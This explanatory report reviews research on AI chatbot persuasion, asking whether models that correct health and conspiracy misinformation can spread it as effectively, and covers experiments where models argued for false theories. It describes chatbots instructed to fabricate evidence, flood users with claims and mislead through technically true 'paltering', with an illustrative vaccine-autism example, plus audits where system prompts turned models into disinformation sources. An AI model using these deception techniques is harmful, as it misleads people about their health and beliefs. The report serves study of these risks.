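# Can AI that corrects health misinformation spread it equally well?

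## What is the dual-use argument, and how persuasive is AI?

Health misinformation is false or misleading information about diseases, medicines and vaccines. Public-health agencies have mostly responded with leaflets, websites and advice from doctors and nurses. In the last few years, researchers have also tried chatbots, which are large language models (LLMs, AI systems trained on text) set up for conversation. Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can address the specific point that worries or misleads someone, at length and at any hour. It might also talk people into false beliefs, though how well it would do so is disputed. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on conspiracy theories and political opinions, and those results may not apply to decisions about vaccines, which have been studied much less.

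*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports the best-known experiment. The researchers asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it in their own words and give their evidence. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarized each description in one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). One belief point is one step on this scale. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to three rounds of conversation, lasting about eight minutes, with a chatbot instructed to argue against the theory, or to a chat about a neutral topic, such as whether dogs are better than cats. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

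Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20 percent. The chatbot lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the neutral chat did in the first of the two main studies, and by 12.3 points more in the second. The researchers found no sign that the effect had faded when they followed up with the first study's participants after ten days and two months. Belief in theories about the COVID-19 pandemic also fell, by about 12 points. Those theories were the closest topic to health in the experiment, which did not measure willingness to get vaccinated. A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

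In 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the paper, issued an expression of concern about it, a notice that tells readers of an unresolved problem. According to Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the manuscript and the published analysis applied the screening criteria differently, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The authors say their corrected analysis matches the original in direction, statistical significance and size, a claim *Science* was still checking when it issued the notice. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes the political scientist Brendan Nyhan, who with his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments. So the effect is probably real, though some of the exact figures may change.

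### The argument and what "equally" means

Costello and colleagues warned that, without guardrails, such models might also convince people of dubious beliefs. A technology is dual-use if the same capability can serve both a beneficial and a harmful purpose. The argument that persuasive chatbots are dual-use runs roughly as follows.

1. A chatbot persuades mainly by supplying many specific claims that bear on what the person has just said.
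2. The person cannot check those claims while the conversation is going on, and so responds to how relevant and convincing they sound.
3. An LLM can write a false claim as quickly and fluently as a true one.
4. A chatbot with instructions to defend a falsehood should therefore persuade about as well as one with instructions to correct it.

People who conclude from this that AI is "equally able" to correct and to mislead may mean different things. They may mean only that a model can argue either side of a question when asked. They may mean that both sides are equally persuasive, so that if a correction shifts belief by ten points, a deception can shift it ten points the other way. Or they may mean that, in practice, people will use chatbots as much to mislead as to correct.

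One of these claims can be true while another is false. A model could write fluent arguments for a flat Earth that convince nobody. It could convince people equally well in both directions and still do little harm, if people who want to deceive can't get an audience to engage with it. And a deceiver with a weaker tool could do more harm than an honest agency does good with a better one, if the deceiver uses the tool far more.

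The main rival to the dual-use argument is the truth-advantage hypothesis, which holds that true claims persuade people more than false ones, other things equal. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) set out the case for it in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. The case is that people are less gullible than most of us assume, strong arguments move them more than weak ones, and true claims have more and better evidence behind them. Once LLMs have made arguments very easy to produce, persuasion depends on the quality of the arguments, which favours true claims.

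The same authors reply that an argument may need only ostensible facts, which are statements presented as facts whether or not they are true. If so, a chatbot could present large amounts of invented evidence and be as persuasive as an honest one. It might even be more persuasive, since it could make the most compelling claim imaginable instead of being limited to true ones.

Much depends on why truth has an advantage. If true claims are more persuasive because more good evidence supports them, a model that is free to invent evidence can make up the shortfall for false ones. Truth's remaining advantage would then depend on people noticing that something is wrong with the invented evidence, in the middle of a conversation and usually on a subject they know less about than the model appears to.

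### Models that argue either side

Models can argue either side of ordinary political questions. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment from late summer 2024 in which chatbots campaigned for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in conversations of about six minutes. Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards him on a 100-point scale.

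Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, arranged ten-minute online debates in which a person faced either another person or GPT-4. They assigned the sides at random, so GPT-4 sometimes argued for the proposition and sometimes against it. In some debates, one side also received basic facts about the opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that people would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.7 percent higher than when they debated a human. Without it, the odds were 21.3 percent higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

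Those figures come from the preprint, which had 820 participants. The version published in 2025 had 900, in 12 conditions (human or AI opponent, with or without personal data, on three groups of topics). GPT-4 with personal data won 64.4 percent of its debates, excluding those in which neither side was more persuasive. That equals odds of about 1.8 to 1, so the two versions report much the same result.

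Salvi and colleagues tested persuasion on debatable questions, so their result doesn't show that a chatbot can persuade people of a falsehood. They wanted propositions for which anyone could quickly think of reasons on both sides. From 60 candidates, they dropped the ten on which people agreed most and then the 20 that were hardest to debate. The remaining topics included whether the penny should stay in circulation and whether scientists should use animals in research. The researchers had already excluded the question of whether human activity is the main cause of climate change, because debating it takes data and research. This selection removed the kind of question on which one side is simply wrong, so GPT-4 never argued for a falsehood when it defended its randomly assigned side.

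The finding about personal data has also held up less well than its fame suggests. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts tested tailored messages on 8,587 people across four political issues. GPT-4 wrote each participant a short message. Some messages were tailored to up to nine of the reader's real attributes, some to false attributes, and the rest were the best general messages the model could write. Averaged over the issues, the correctly tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 percentage points and the general ones by 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. On sanctions against China, the tailored messages did clearly worse, moving opinion by 7.3 points compared with 11.9 for the general ones. Using more attributes did not make the messages more persuasive.

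Critics objected that testing one model with one way of prompting could not show that tailoring fails, and Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024). A single written message also gives less room for tailoring than a debate does. However, the clear result in Salvi and colleagues' preprint is that GPT-4 with personal data beat humans, which doesn't show that the data made GPT-4 better. A later and much larger set of experiments tried three methods of personalization in live conversation and found an average gain of 0.43 points. Misleading people with a chatbot apparently doesn't require personal data on each of them.

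### Persuasion by volume

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports those larger experiments, which are the best evidence for the first step of the dual-use argument. The researchers had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 LLMs, which was instructed to persuade them of a stance on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that stance from 0 to 100 before and after. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41 percent further than a 200-word message from the same model.

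Model size mattered less than many people had feared. Ten times the computing power in training was associated with about 1.6 points more persuasion. Post-training, the further training a model gets after learning from a mass of text, made more difference. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also trained a separate model to pick the reply it predicted would be most persuasive from a dozen or more drafts. This raised a small open model that can run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o, so a deceiver would not need the cooperation of a leading AI company.

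The researchers also compared eight strategies for instructing the model, including storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's own experience. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Deep canvassing and moral appeals did worse than that basic instruction.

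The successful settings all had high information density, meaning that the chatbot made many checkable factual claims in a conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Information density accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect between the experimental conditions, and 75 percent among the models that companies had post-trained themselves.

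An LLM with web search, whose ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings, judged 81 percent of the chatbots' claims accurate. But the settings that made the chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to supply facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other strategies. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the chatbots made about 22 claims per conversation, and nearly 30 percent were inaccurate. Across all conditions, they averaged about 6 claims per conversation, with 16 percent inaccurate.

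For a given total number of claims, inaccurate ones did not make the chatbots more persuasive. In one arm of the experiment, the researchers told a large open model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than when it had the ordinary instruction to give facts. This was a weak test, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the most likely explanation is that models make more errors when they produce more claims than they have good material for. Inaccuracy also does not seem to have made the chatbots less persuasive, as it would have if true claims had an advantage.

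Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested the role of volume more directly by slowing the AI down. They compared several AI models with human persuaders in text conversations, including 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters picked the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

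The researchers then limited the AI to human length and speed. Its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its persuasive advantage over the debaters disappeared. By then, the debaters had received eight hours of coaching against the AI. Across 13 human and AI conditions, the average number of claims closely predicted persuasive effect (an R² of 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit). The number of accurate claims predicted it less well, with an R² of 0.75. This evidence is limited because it rests on only 13 averages and slowing a chatbot changes more than its claim count, but the results are consistent with those of 2025.

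The dual-use argument assumes that people cannot tell good claims from bad ones as they hear them, and this is the step that a believer in the truth advantage would most want to deny. This experiment also supports that assumption, at least on contested policy questions. After each conversation, participants said whether they felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Their suspicion was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Inaccurate claims were also as closely associated as accurate ones with the feeling of having learned a lot.

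### Outside the laboratory

Experiments show that chatbots have considerable power to persuade, but provide little evidence about whether people will use that power equally for good and ill. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people, in which seven leading LLMs outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also measured behavior. When participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

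Political persuasion fades, however. Five to ten months after the conversations with debaters, canvassers and AI, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The conspiracy believers in the 2024 study showed no such decline over two months. Perhaps people are slower to return to a belief about what happened, once they have lost the evidence for it, than to an opinion about what the government should do, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

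A more basic limit is that participants in nearly all of this research had agreed to be paid for a conversation with a persuader. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion without that agreement. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against the user's existing view of a certain economic policy whenever the policy came up naturally. Others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

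The paper concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to argue with it. Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that the superhuman persuasion found in studies has not appeared in the world at all. The lack of evidence is weak support for that claim, because people who run covert campaigns try to hide them, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that influence operations already use AI for two-way conversations with the public. Honest persuaders also need a willing audience. Costello and colleagues thought it unlikely that many entrenched conspiracy believers would choose to talk to a chatbot that disagreed with them.

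### The missing comparison

To learn whether falsehood persuades as well as truth, researchers would have to take claims they know to be true or false, randomly assign people to a chatbot that defends or attacks each claim, and compare how far each group's views move. The 2024 experiment on conspiracy theories ran in only one direction. The political experiments ran in both, but on questions such as tax, sanctions or the penny, where neither answer is false in the way that a claim of a faked moon landing is. The fact-checks of 2025 and 2026 come closer, but they cover individual statements, not the conclusions the chatbots argued for. A chatbot can defend a sensible policy with an invented statistic or a false theory with accurate ones, so the accuracy of its statements doesn't show whether its conclusion is true.

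In 1.2 percent of cases in the 2024 data, the chatbot was by accident told to argue against something true, because the participant had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control experiments. The chatbot had the same instructions as in other conversations, but belief did not fall. The estimate was a rise of 6.5 points, though with so few people the true change could be anywhere from a drop of 39 points to a rise of 52. This result is consistent with a truth advantage, but the chatbot may not have denied what it had learned was true, in which case nobody argued the false side. In 2026, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested both sides directly, with chatbots that argued for a conspiracy theory in some conversations and against it in others.

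## Can a chatbot raise false beliefs as far as it lowers them?

On average, a chatbot can raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as it can lower it, at least among people who are undecided about the theory. Costello and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,996 American adults talked with an LLM about a conspiracy theory they were undecided about. The researchers restricted the LLM to accurate claims in the third experiment and allowed it to make up evidence in the other three. When they were allowed to make up evidence, all but one of the models raised belief roughly as much as they lowered it.

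### How the experiments worked

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave their reasons for partly believing and partly doubting it. They then rated an LLM's one-sentence summary of the theory, as in the 2024 experiment, and only those who rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100 could continue. Starting everyone near the middle avoids comparing believers with skeptics. Those groups differ in many ways besides their beliefs, so a chatbot might move one further than the other for reasons unrelated to the side it argued.

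The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued against the theory (debunking) or for it, which they call "bunking". They instructed both chatbots to build the most compelling case they could and to argue as a confident expert, changing only the side. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned them that the study might include inaccurate information. A typical conversation lasted five to six minutes in the first two studies and almost ten in the fourth. Participants then rated the theory again.

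Everyone in the bunking group also received a correction before leaving. They first read a notice that the AI might have used false or fabricated information. A second chatbot, which had the full transcript, then rebutted the false claims, and participants gave a third rating. An automated fact-check classified 91 percent of the theories as false and 2 percent as true, so bunking nearly always meant arguing for something false.

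### How far beliefs moved

The table gives the average change in belief points for each model that generally followed its instructions.

| Model | Rise after bunking | Fall after debunking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed (Study 1) | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard (Study 2) | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Study 4) | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Study 4) | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 (Study 4) | 20.9 | 18.5 |

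Study 1 had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o that had lost nearly all its safeguards through further training. The difference between how much the chatbot raised beliefs and how much it lowered them could easily be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval for that difference runs from 1 point in favour of lowering to 4 points in favour of raising, so a large difference either way is unlikely.

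Study 2 repeated the experiment on 814 people with the standard GPT-4o and again found no clear difference between how far the chatbot raised belief and how far it lowered it. OpenAI's safeguards did almost nothing to prevent bunking. The standard model tried to persuade people of the conspiracy theory in 97 percent of the bunking conversations, the same rate as the version without safeguards.

In Study 2, the fact-check rated 22.8 percent of the bunking chatbot's supporting claims false, compared with 4.5 percent of the debunking chatbot's. If people had noticed and discounted the false claims, bunking should have had a smaller effect than it did. The result is evidence against the truth-advantage hypothesis, at least when a model is free to lie.

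Study 4 had 1,272 people each talk with one of four models that were among the most advanced at the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when told to promote them. The other three moved belief by an average of about 20 points in each direction. These effects may be larger partly because the models in Study 4 wrote about twice as many words per conversation as the standard GPT-4o. But the participants were also younger on average, and the models differed in many other ways.

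The difference between bunking and debunking varied by model. Claude was 6 points better at bunking than at debunking, while Gemini was 9 points worse. Gemini's gap is more than a third of its debunking effect, though Costello and colleagues describe these differences as fairly small. Gemini did not attempt to bunk in 12 percent of the conversations where it should have, which probably explains some of its gap.

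Claude raised belief further than Gemini did, although the fact-check rated 40.7 percent of Claude's claims for false beliefs as false, compared with 88.6 percent of Gemini's. A chatbot evidently doesn't need to lie in most of its claims to mislead people, but two models are too few to show that heavy lying backfires.

In one extreme case from Study 2, a participant had heard that the government spreads "chemtrails" (chemicals supposedly released by aircraft) to control people's behavior, and rated the idea at 49. GPT-4o endorsed it and supplied fabricated evidence. The participant went from tentative concerns to calling for people to stand up to those in power, and the rating rose to 99, an increase about four times the average. In a second conversation, GPT-4o corrected the claim by explaining that the trails are contrails, the ordinary condensation trails of aircraft, and the rating fell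 to 10.

### Where the symmetry fails

Debunking and bunking changed beliefs by similar amounts on average, but the pattern of changes differed. In Study 1, debunking moved 16 percent of participants by 40 points or more, while bunking moved only 7 percent that far and more often produced small changes. Bunking seems to have convinced many people that a theory might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller number to more or less abandon theirs. Debunking also produced more large changes in Study 4.

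This may be a truth advantage for the changes that matter most, as Costello and colleagues suggest. However, the scale could explain part of it. People who started above 60 had no room to rise by 40 points, just as those who started below 40 had no room to fall that far. The average starting belief was 55, so the first group was probably larger.

The corrections also worked well. In Study 1, belief fell by 19.2 points after the correction and ended 5.8 points below where it had been before the bunking. In Study 2, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below. But these corrections came within minutes, from a chatbot that had the transcript of the first conversation, which a public-health agency would rarely have.

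The bunking may have had a lasting effect even though people ended below their starting level. People in Study 1 who only had a debunking conversation ended 12.1 points below their starting level, about twice as far as those who were misled and then corrected. The comparison is rough, because the correction targeted particular false claims while the debunking targeted the whole theory. But it suggests that reaching people first is better than correcting them later.

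Debunking and bunking differed most in their effect on what people were willing to say publicly. In Study 4, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. Five LLMs judged whether each post supported or opposed the theory. After debunking, the share of people who would post in support fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After bunking, the share who would post in support rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, but all three increases could be due to chance.

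Costello and colleagues put the overall advantage of debunking at 28 to 1 in the full sample, and at about 3 to 1 in conversations where the model argued for its assigned side. The second figure better indicates what a model willing to deceive could achieve, because GPT-5.2's refusal to bunk inflates the first. Debunking also affected sharing more than bunking did, even among people whose belief had not moved in the chatbot's direction, possibly because people fear that sharing something that may be false will hurt their reputation, and so need more confidence to post a theory than to entertain it privately.

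This would slow the spread of a false belief from people misled by a chatbot to the people they know. But the posts were hypothetical, since the researchers thought it unethical to get people to publish conspiracy theories. People can also act on a belief without posting about it.

### Trust in the chatbot that misled them

People generally liked the bunking chatbot better. In Study 1, they rated the strength of its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking chatbot. They also felt that it gave them more new information (6.15 against 5.14 on a 10-point scale) and was more collaborative. They saw the two as about equally unbiased. The pattern was the same in Study 2. Participants may have preferred the bunking chatbot because it encouraged an idea they found partly credible, while the debunking chatbot had to challenge it.

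Trust in generative AI rose in both groups in Study 1, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after bunking and 0.37 after debunking. The difference between the groups was small but statistically significant. In Study 2, the difference was about as small but not quite statistically significant.

One sentence in the paper seems to contradict all this. It reports that evaluations and trust were higher in the debunking group when conversations in which the model complied were pooled across all four studies. The abstract, the discussion, and the results of Studies 1 and 2 all state the opposite. The pooled difference in trust, 0.09 standard deviations, is also the same size as in each of those two studies, so someone most likely swapped the labels of the two groups. Until the authors clear this up, the results of the individual studies are safer to use.

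In an exploratory analysis of all four studies, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, whether the chatbot was raising or lowering false beliefs. Frequent users of AI changed theirs less. Political views, religiosity and age did not reliably predict how much someone's beliefs would change.

### What the design leaves open

None of the four studies had a control group. Costello and colleagues left it out because people who talked to a chatbot about something unrelated in earlier experiments hardly changed their beliefs. The claim that bunking and debunking have equal effects depends on the assumption that beliefs would also have stayed about the same here without persuasion, though the difference between the two groups does not. If just thinking about a theory for several minutes raised belief by 2 points, the true effects in Study 1 would be a rise of 11.6 points and a fall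 of 14.1, so debunking would be stronger. Costello and colleagues' 2024 control group consisted of people who already believed their theory, and undecided people's ratings may be less stable.

The result also has limited practical relevance because it covers only undecided people. An agency often wants to reach people who firmly believe a falsehood, and someone spreading one may have to persuade people who find it absurd. The 2024 experiment showed that debunking works on believers, but no study in the 2026 paper tested whether bunking works on people who are confident that a theory is false.

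There is some reason to think a chatbot would be less effective at raising false beliefs than at lowering them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss some of them with an LLM that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. Arguing for the truth gave the LLM an advantage only when people were already very confident in their own answer. If beliefs about conspiracies work the same way, Costello and colleagues studied the people least likely to show a truth advantage. Conspiracy beliefs may differ from reasoning puzzles, though, because few people care much about the answers to puzzles.

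The 2024 study found that debunking weakened people's false beliefs for at least two months. The most serious gap in the evidence is whether false beliefs strengthened by a chatbot would also last. Nobody knows, because the researchers had to correct them within minutes. Those beliefs might fade as people come across contrary evidence, or they might last because most people never check. To find out, researchers would have to leave people misinformed for weeks.

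### Does the result carry over to vaccines?

The same ethical problem is worse for vaccines, since someone who believes a false claim may leave a child unprotected. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to chatbots arguing for and against a vaccine. Existing trials test only whether chatbots can increase support for vaccination. In *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025), researchers instructed chatbots to encourage parents to vaccinate their children against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* reports a trial in China that compared a chatbot with usual care. *Critically examining the potential for Generative AI conversations to reduce vaccine skepticism* compared ChatGPT with a fact sheet that corrected myths.

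*Chat but Verify*, by Liao and Sundar, comes closer to testing whether a chatbot can raise false beliefs. It reports how 477 adults responded to an AI health assistant that gave them misinformation, including the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). The assistant was more conversational with some participants, and those participants trusted it more, apparently because its style weakened their assumption that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgment.

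The researchers also varied whether participants could verify what the assistant told them. Some had no way to do so, some saw only a warning icon, some had to click a button to check, and some could choose whether to click. The icon made no difference. People who checked found the information less credible, but only about half of those with a choice did.

This study shows that a friendly style can make false health advice more credible. It can't show whether falsehood persuades as well as truth, because every participant received misinformation. Unlike the chatbots in the conspiracy experiments, the assistant also couldn't argue freely. A Russian newspaper article, Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), reports that all participants saw the same prepared dialogue.

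Evidence about ordinary use is more reassuring but weaker. In *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues* (Lu, 2026), 149 American students used ChatGPT to evaluate information about flu vaccination, including common myths. Their misconceptions fell from 2.93 to 2.43 on a seven-point scale, and their attitudes to the vaccine became more positive. There was no control group, so some of the change may come from answering the same questions twice. Nobody had told ChatGPT to defend the myths, so the study tested its default behavior, which someone trying to spread misinformation would change.

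A national poll seems to suggest the opposite. In May 2026, the health policy organization KFF (2026) surveyed 2,480 US adults about several vaccine myths, including the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine has been proven to cause autism. Among people who used AI for health advice at least weekly, 35 percent thought the claim was probably or definitely true, compared with 20 percent of those who never did. The link between AI use and belief in vaccine myths remained after KFF controlled for factors such as age, race and ethnicity, education and political party.

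This correlation comes from a single survey, which can't show whether chatbots spread the myths or something else explains the link. People who already doubt official advice may be more inclined to ask a chatbot. Heavy users may also get more health information from social media, which had a slightly stronger link with belief in the autism myth. People without a doctor or other provider they trust were also more likely to believe vaccine myths, and they may have more reason to turn to AI.

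The poll is more useful for showing how many people are undecided, like the participants in the conspiracy experiments. For each of the four myths KFF asked about, at least half of adults answered "probably true" or "probably false". Among parents who had skipped or delayed recommended vaccines for their children, 45 percent gave mixed and mostly uncertain answers across the four. So although Costello and colleagues' focus on undecided people is a serious limitation for entrenched conspiracy beliefs, it may be less of one for beliefs about vaccines.

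Results may still differ for vaccines. Many parents can ask a doctor they trust about a vaccine, but few people know an expert on a supposed government plot. That should make false claims about vaccines easier to correct. On the other hand, someone who wants to discourage vaccination may only need to make parents unsure enough to postpone an appointment, rather than convince them that a myth is true, and bunking most reliably produced small increases in belief.

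## Can a model be made to persuade only towards the truth?

The bunking results described so far come from chatbots that Costello and colleagues allowed to make up evidence. In Study 3 they withdrew that permission and gave the standard GPT-4o a truth constraint, an instruction to persuade only with accurate claims. They put it in the system prompt, where a chatbot's deployer gives it instructions that users normally do not see. Among 818 participants, debunking lowered belief by 10.98 points, about as much as before. Bunking raised it by 4.55 points, compared with 11.9 in Study 2.

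The researchers call these results exploratory because they did not register a separate plan for Study 3. That is a minor weakness, since they reused the registered plan for Study 2 and settled on the new instruction before collecting any data. A bigger weakness is that they recruited participants for the two studies separately, and those in Study 3 were about 11 years younger on average. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between bunking and debunking within Study 3, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the two sides.

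### Why bunking became weaker

Part of the decline occurred because the model argued for its assigned side less often. GPT-4o complied in 85.2 percent of the bunking conversations, down from 97 percent in Study 2, and in 99.5 percent of the debunking ones. The researchers read 60 conversations in which it had not tried to bunk and found that it often began to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in the non-compliant conversations.

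The chatbot was also less persuasive when it did comply, with only 64 percent of its Study 2 effect. Costello and colleagues attribute the overall decline largely to non-compliance, but judging by their figures, the two causes seem to have mattered about equally. Belief must have risen by about 7.8 points in the compliant conversations to give an average of 4.55. So bunking lost roughly 4 points because the arguments were weaker, and another 3 because some conversations had the opposite effect. This split is approximate, since GPT-4o may have failed to comply mainly on the theories that are hardest to defend.

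The researchers also compared the two sides using only conversations in which GPT-4o complied, or would have complied, with an instruction to bunk. Debunking was still 3.1 points stronger, but the confidence interval runs from almost zero to 6.1. So there is only fairly weak evidence that honest arguments for false theories are less persuasive than honest arguments against them.

The constraint changed what the chatbot claimed. Among claims supporting its side, the share that were false fell from 22.8 to 5.9 percent in bunking conversations and from 4.5 to 4.0 percent in debunking ones. GPT-4o could evidently tell true claims from false ones well enough to follow the instruction. The number of relevant, checkable claims stayed at about 12 per conversation, although that average combines bunking and debunking conversations. If the chatbot persuaded people less while making about as many claims,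 the number of claims can't be all that matters. This fits the idea that any truth advantage comes from having more good evidence to draw on.

### Misleading people with true statements

Bunking still raised belief under the truth constraint. Costello and colleagues think the chatbot was paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

A chatbot could use only true statements to promote the myth that the MMR vaccine causes autism. It might say that autism diagnoses have risen greatly since doctors began giving the vaccine, that parents often notice the first signs at about the age when children receive it, and that the US government has paid compensation for vaccine injuries. A fact-checker who checked each statement separately would have to pass them all. But the chatbot would have left out that doctors now diagnose autism much more broadly, and that large studies find it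 just as common among unvaccinated children. To catch the deception, the fact-checker would have to consider what the statements imply together and whether the evidence as a whole supports it.

This example is only an illustration, as the experiment was about conspiracy theories. But bunking didn't depend on frequent lies there. In the quarter of Study 2's bunking conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 11.5 points, almost the same as the average for all of them. Those conversations may have been about theories with more truth in them. The constraint may also have weakened bunking by making the chatbot add context and concede points, as well as by removing false claims.

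### A model that would not promote conspiracy theories

A truth constraint in the system prompt can help an honest organization, but someone who wants to mislead people will leave it out. Costello and colleagues describe their constraint as a proof of concept rather than a robust safeguard. To stop a dishonest customer, the model's developer has to build the constraint into the model or the service around it.

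OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came close to persuading only towards the truth in Study 4. Although it was free to invent evidence, it complied in only 21.4 percent of the bunking conversations, argued against the theory in 62.5 percent, and declined in 15.6 percent. Only 3.6 percent of its claims for the theories were false. Belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to persuade, a slightly larger drop than GPT-4o achieved in the earlier studies when told to debunk. The share of people who would post in support of their theory fell by 20.8 percentage points.

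The other three models had the same instructions. Gemini 3 Pro complied in 88 percent of bunking conversations, Grok 4 in 94 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 in 97 percent. So a developer can make a capable model far better at debunking than at bunking, but this doesn't happen by default. The experiment doesn't show whether OpenAI intended its model to behave this way or whether the behavior was a by-product of other training.

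Tests of slightly older models suggest that the answer depends on what developers choose to treat as harmful. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade people to do clearly harmful things, such as join a terrorist group. On conspiracy theories and undermining human control over AI, they refused only 15 to 20 percent of the time, though earlier models had hardly refused at all. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request.

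Chatbots are also selective when nobody has told them to mislead. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026) asked seven chatbots about nine conspiracy theories in late 2024, writing as a casually curious user. They concluded that the chatbots' safeguards concentrated on racist theories, national traumas such as 9/11 and well-established political issues.

Safeguards also change from one version to the next. Kowal and colleagues found that how readily Gemini Pro argued for harmful things rose and fell over a year of releases, with no overall trend. Google upgraded the Gemini model while Costello and colleagues were collecting data from it. A test result therefore applies to one version of a model, and a buyer may find that the next behaves differently.

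Making a model persuade only towards the truth also means relying on its judgment of what is true. A model that argued against every conspiracy theory would mislead people about the few that are true.

### Safeguards against false health claims

Researchers have audited models to see whether they will produce false health claims, but these audits did not measure whether anyone believed the claims.

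The best-known result is now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since replaced all five models it covered. Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*, instructed the models to answer health questions incorrectly. They did this through developer access, which customers use to build their own products on a company's model. Of 100 answers, 88 were disinformation, including claims that vaccines cause autism and that HIV is airborne. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta gave false answers every time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 8 of 20 times. The researchers took Claude's result as a sign that better safeguards were feasible, according to Cyprus Mail's *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (2025).

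Many of the same researchers later audited the apps that the public uses. Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, sent 90 requests for disinformation to each of six platforms in late November 2025. The requests covered six myths, including the one about vaccines and autism. Thirty asked for the false content directly and 60 asked indirectly. The table gives the share of requests that produced disinformation, which the researchers defined as a false claim presented as fact with no correction or disclaimer.

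| Platform and model | Direct requests | Indirect requests |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0% | 0% |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0% | 97% |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 47% | 77% |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 47% | 87% |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 63% | 58% |

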